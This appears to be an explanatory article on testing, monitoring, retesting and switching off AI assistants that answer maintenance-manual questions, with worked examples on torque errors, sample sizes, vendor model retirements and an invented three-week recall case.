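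Test questions that a model writes from the manual are much weaker evidence of how the assistant will perform in the hangar. The model has read the manual, so its questions tend to use the manual's terms, which makes the right page easier to find. If every question has an answer in the manual, the set also can't test whether the assistant declines to answer when the manual has none. Covering all chapters evenly gives a rarely used chapter as much weight as the one on brakes. Real searches may therefore do worse than the test searches, as they did when Jo's technicians tried that search system.

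A model can still help by writing misspelled or abbreviated versions of real questions for a technician to check. Ten versions of one question test more ways of wording it, but they don't count as ten separate questions in the arithmetic below.

### Why similarity scores miss dangerous errors

Many published tests compare the assistant's answer with a reference answer and report how similar they are. BERTScore, the measure that Ha and colleagues used, works much like their page search. It matches the embedding of each fragment of the reference with the closest one in the answer, then averages the results:

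recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th of the m fragments in the reference, yⱼ is that of the j-th fragment in the answer, and cos is a measure of closeness that equals 1 for a perfect match. The same calculation in the other direction gives precision, and the final score combines the two.

BERTScore can miss a wrong torque value because the value is only one or two of the many text fragments it compares. The embeddings of "25" and "35" are also close, since both numbers appear in the same kinds of sentence. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem with financial text. "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%" scored 0.976 for similarity, higher than the 0.964 for a pair with 3.56% and 4%. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, had already reported that it "finds it difficult to detect factual errors",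 such as a translation that says Tuesday instead of Monday.

A simpler score that counts shared words makes the problem easy to follow:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in reference + words in answer)

Take this 20-word reference: "Release hydraulic pressure before disconnecting any line. Refit the pump. Tighten the mounting bolts to 25 N·m with lubricated threads."

| Answer | Overlap | Safe to follow? |
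|---|---|---|
| The reference with 35 N·m instead of 25 | 0.95 | No, the torque is wrong |
| The reference without its first sentence | 0.79 | No, the warning is missing |
| "Depressurise the system before opening any line. Install the pump. Torque the fixing bolts to 25 N·m, threads lubricated." | 0.62 | Yes |

The only safe answer has the lowest score. BERTScore would give the third answer a higher score because it recognises synonyms, but it would also rate the answer with the wrong torque as almost perfect.

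Published results show the same problem. In Ha and colleagues' test, a correct torque answer scored 0.866, slightly below the average of 0.872 for all the answers. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two maintenance assistants at the engineering company Bosch. The assistants' similarity scores were fairly close, at 73 and 83 percent, but an expert grading the answers for correctness gave the first assistant 45 percent of the available marks and the second 84 percent.

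Using a language model to grade answers doesn't necessarily help. Rossi and colleagues had three models grade how closely each answer's content matched the reference. On 33 answers that people also scored, the individual models' scores had correlations of 0.34 to 0.48 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the best way of combining the models reached 0.69. In the main experiment, the models' scores did not fall strongly as the questions became vaguer, but people who read the answers found that the share of wrong procedures rose from 8 to 56 percent.

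### Checks to use instead

The test should ask whether a technician could safely act on the response. Five checks cover most of this:

| Check | The response passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact values | Every number, unit and condition matches the source |
| Complete steps | Every step is there, in the right order, with none added |
| Warnings kept | Every warning that applies appears in full, before the step it covers |
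| Correct page | The cited page and revision apply to this machine and contain the answer |
| Correct refusal | The assistant refuses when there is no approved answer, and only then |

A response should pass only if it passes every check that applies to it. Averaging the check results would give the answer with 35 N·m a score of 80 percent because everything else in it is correct.

Software can check values and page references against the test set, and it can detect refusals that follow a fixed form. A person needs to judge steps that the assistant has reworded. Testing has to check both that the assistant refuses when it should and that it answers when it should, because an assistant that refused every question would never state a wrong torque, but technicians would soon stop using it.

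### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the assistant passes every test. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for samples larger than 30.

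| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong answers a week at that limit, if staff ask 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

With 1 failure in 300 tests, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. If developers correct that failure, they need to test the assistant on new questions. A clean rerun of the same 300 doesn't bring the limit back to 1 percent, because they have now fitted the assistant to those questions.

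The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what technicians will ask. A thousand neatly typed questions answered without a failure put no limit on the failure rate for questions written in shorthand. The rule further assumes that the assistant doesn't change after the test and that the graders notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever someone reports zero events. A test graded with BERTScore could show no failures because the score can't detect a wrong torque value.

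*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 300 clean tests include only 50 questions about hydraulics, the limit for hydraulics is 6 percent. An organisation that wants a limit of 1 percent for questions where an error could injure someone needs 300 clean tests of that kind alone.

Repeating a test question can reveal failures that a single run misses, although asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't make 300 independent tests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran prompts from a safety benchmark 5 times and then 150 times. Of the prompts with no failure in the first 5 runs, 16 percent produced at least one in the longer test with a Qwen model, and 3.8 percent did with a Gemma model. The overall failure rate hardly changed. A broad sample of questions is therefore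 better for estimating the overall rate, while questions where a failure would be most dangerous are worth repeating many times.

For plant systems, CISA and its partners advise testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, before testing in production. For an assistant that answers questions from maintenance manuals, the last stage could be a silent trial. Technicians work from the ordinary manual while the assistant answers the same real questions without showing them its answers, and an engineer compares those answers with what the technicians found.

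### What should trigger a retest

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, documents and tools that the organisation tested.

| Change | What it can break | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Anything, including refusals and use of the form | The whole test set |
| Prompt edit | Behaviour that seems unrelated to the edited line | The whole test set |
| Manual revision | Old values that remain, missing pages, wrong effectivity labels | Questions on the changed tasks, and a sample of the rest |
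| New tool | Calls with wrong values, or calls when nobody asked for an action | The tool's limits and permissions, and ordinary questions that should not use it |
| New search software or settings | Which pages the model receives | The whole test set |

The test set can go out of date. If a reference answer still gives 35 N·m after the manual changes to 25 N·m, a correct answer will fail the test and the old one will pass. The document controller should update the affected reference answers at the same time as the manual pages.

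After a change, the total score can hide new faults. If a new model corrects 12 answers but gets 4 wrong that the old model got right, the score rises by 8. Someone should still read those 4 before release, because one of them could leave out a warning.

### When the vendor replaces the model

An organisation can postpone a prompt edit, but it usually can't stop a vendor from retiring a model. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told customers it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A workshop that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would probably have to change models again sooner than if it switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

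OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the answers in the Cessna 172 test, on 14 January 2027. It announced this on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. After the shutdown, other researchers won't be able to repeat the test with the same model through OpenAI's standard service.

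Retesting on this schedule takes a lot of work. If an expert needs two minutes to grade each of 3,000 answers, grading one retest takes 100 hours, though software checks can shorten this. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both models before switching. This is possible only while the old model still works, so the organisation should start soon after the notice arrives.

The organization should also keep its prompts, test questions and results in its own files. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, and for the reusable prompts stored on its service.

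Choosing a dated model version, where the vendor offers one, prevents an unannounced move to a newer version, but the vendor can still retire the chosen version. A model that runs on the organisation's own hardware can stay in service for as long as the organisation wants, so test results stay valid for longer. However, the organisation has to maintain the hardware and misses improvements in newer models.

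### Logs, thresholds and the off switch

After release, the log should let an investigator reconstruct any answer. CISA and its partners ask for timestamps, inputs and outputs. A maintenance log also needs the user, the machine, the job number, the pages retrieved with their revisions, any tool calls, and the answer exactly as the technician saw it. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt and document collection. The job number is easy to leave out because the assistant can answer without it, but it connects an answer to a machine. The organisation should keep the log for at least as long as the maintenance records it supports.

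Every answer needs a button for reporting a problem, and someone has to reply to the reports or people will stop sending them. Reports cover only the errors that users notice, so an engineer should also check a random sample of the answers that nobody reported.

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Owners should switch off a manual assistant at once after some events, such as a confirmed wrong value that could injure someone, or a withdrawn page shown as current. For less serious errors, the limit should be high enough that normal variation seldom reaches it. Suppose 1 percent of answers normally contain a minor error, an engineer checks 100 random answers a week, and the limit is four errors. Chance alone will produce four or more errors in about 2 percent of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, the checks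 will reach the same limit in about 74 percent of weeks.

Any technician should be free to stop using the assistant and open the manual. The shift supervisor should be able to switch it off for the whole site without asking anyone, because a false alarm at worst slows down searches. The assistant's owner and the quality department should both agree, after a retest, before it is switched back on. For an agent, the switch also has to disable its account and cancel pending tool calls. These measures depend on technicians being able to open the ordinary manual viewer when the assistant is off, so the site should practise working without the assistant.

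A named person should receive notices from vendors about retired models, security faults and errors in digital manuals. Some of this work can be automated. For example, the organisation's software could check a model's shutdown date every day through OpenAI's service.

### Recalling a wrong instruction after three weeks

In this invented case, a mechanic notices on 30 November that the assistant gives a torque of 21 N·m for a fuel filter housing. The correct value for that aircraft is 12 N·m, and overtightening can crack the housing and cause a fuel leak. The assistant's figure comes from a genuine page for an earlier version of the filter.

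The supervisor switches off the assistant, warns the current shift and holds any open filter jobs. The document controller then checks the collection's change history to find when the problem began. It shows that someone entered the wrong effectivity label on 9 November, so the search has to cover three weeks.

The quality engineer searches the log for the page's identifier, because technicians will have worded their questions differently. The search returns 46 entries in which the assistant displayed the page. Five have no job number, and the other 41 belong to 31 jobs, each on a different aircraft.

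| Jobs found in the log | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The page was right for the aircraft | 12 | None |
| Wrong page, work not yet done | 4 | Replace the instruction |
| Wrong page, work done, aircraft still in the hangar | 3 | Inspect before release |
| Wrong page, work done, aircraft back in service | 12 | Contact the operator and arrange an inspection |

The engineer can't identify everyone who used the value from the log alone. A technician may have told it to a colleague or written it in a notebook, and the five entries without job numbers could be for any aircraft. The engineer also searches the maintenance records for every job on this type of filter on the affected aircraft since 9 November. There are 24, including the 15 completed jobs already found. For the other nine, the engineer asks the technicians which value they used and adds the aircraft to the inspection list unless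 there is good evidence that they used 12 N·m.

The wrong value may also be in work cards drafted during those weeks, in stored answers and on tablets that have been offline. The people responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness decide how urgent each inspection is and whether any aircraft must stop flying. If the manual doesn't cover an overtightened housing, they get advice from the manufacturer. The controller corrects the label and adds the question to the test set before the assistant returns to service.

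If the log had recorded only questions and answers, the shop would have had to treat all 24 aircraft as suspect from the start. Without the change history, it wouldn't have known how far back to look.

### Results from assistants in use

The most detailed field results come from the Bosch production line. Zhang and colleagues report that their assistant ran there for eight months and gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 answers, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of them were wrong, or 3.75 percent of all answers.

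Nobody checked the other 10,135 answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore call 96.25 percent an upper bound on accuracy, but also treat it as an indication that the assistant meets their requirement of at least 70 percent. An upper bound can't show that, although the assistant may well meet the requirement. If 2 percent of the unflagged answers were wrong, that would add about 200 errors and raise the error rate from 3.75 to 5.7 percent. Checking a random sample of 300 unflagged answers would have given a much better estimate and taken 25 hours at five minutes each.

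The reports were still useful to the plant. Its IT team built a dashboard that counts questions about stations whose records nobody had loaded, and questions for which the assistant found no relevant past fault, including 72 about one station. The team can use these counts to decide which records to add or correct first.

In testing before release, the assistant found the right document first for 25 of 26 questions, compared with 16 for an ordinary search system. The improvement is large, but with so few questions the assistant's true rate could be anywhere from about 81 to 99 percent. The test used GPT-4.5. OpenAI shut down its preview version of that model in July 2025, apparently before the eight months began, so the assistant on the production line probably used a different model.

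*AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026) describes a smaller pilot that used 30 prompts about an older asset-management system. Median task time fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, and users completed 76 percent of tasks without asking for help, up from 58 percent. The assistant failed or declined to answer 7 percent of prompts, compared with 14 percent for the baseline. Because this figure combines failures with refusals, part of the apparent improvement could come from the assistant answering questions it should have declined.

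Neither report records how often someone followed a wrong instruction or what happened to the machine afterwards. No published field study appears to give error rates by severity, check a random sample of unreported answers, or compare faults and rework before and after an assistant was introduced. An organisation that keeps the log described above could do all three with its own data.
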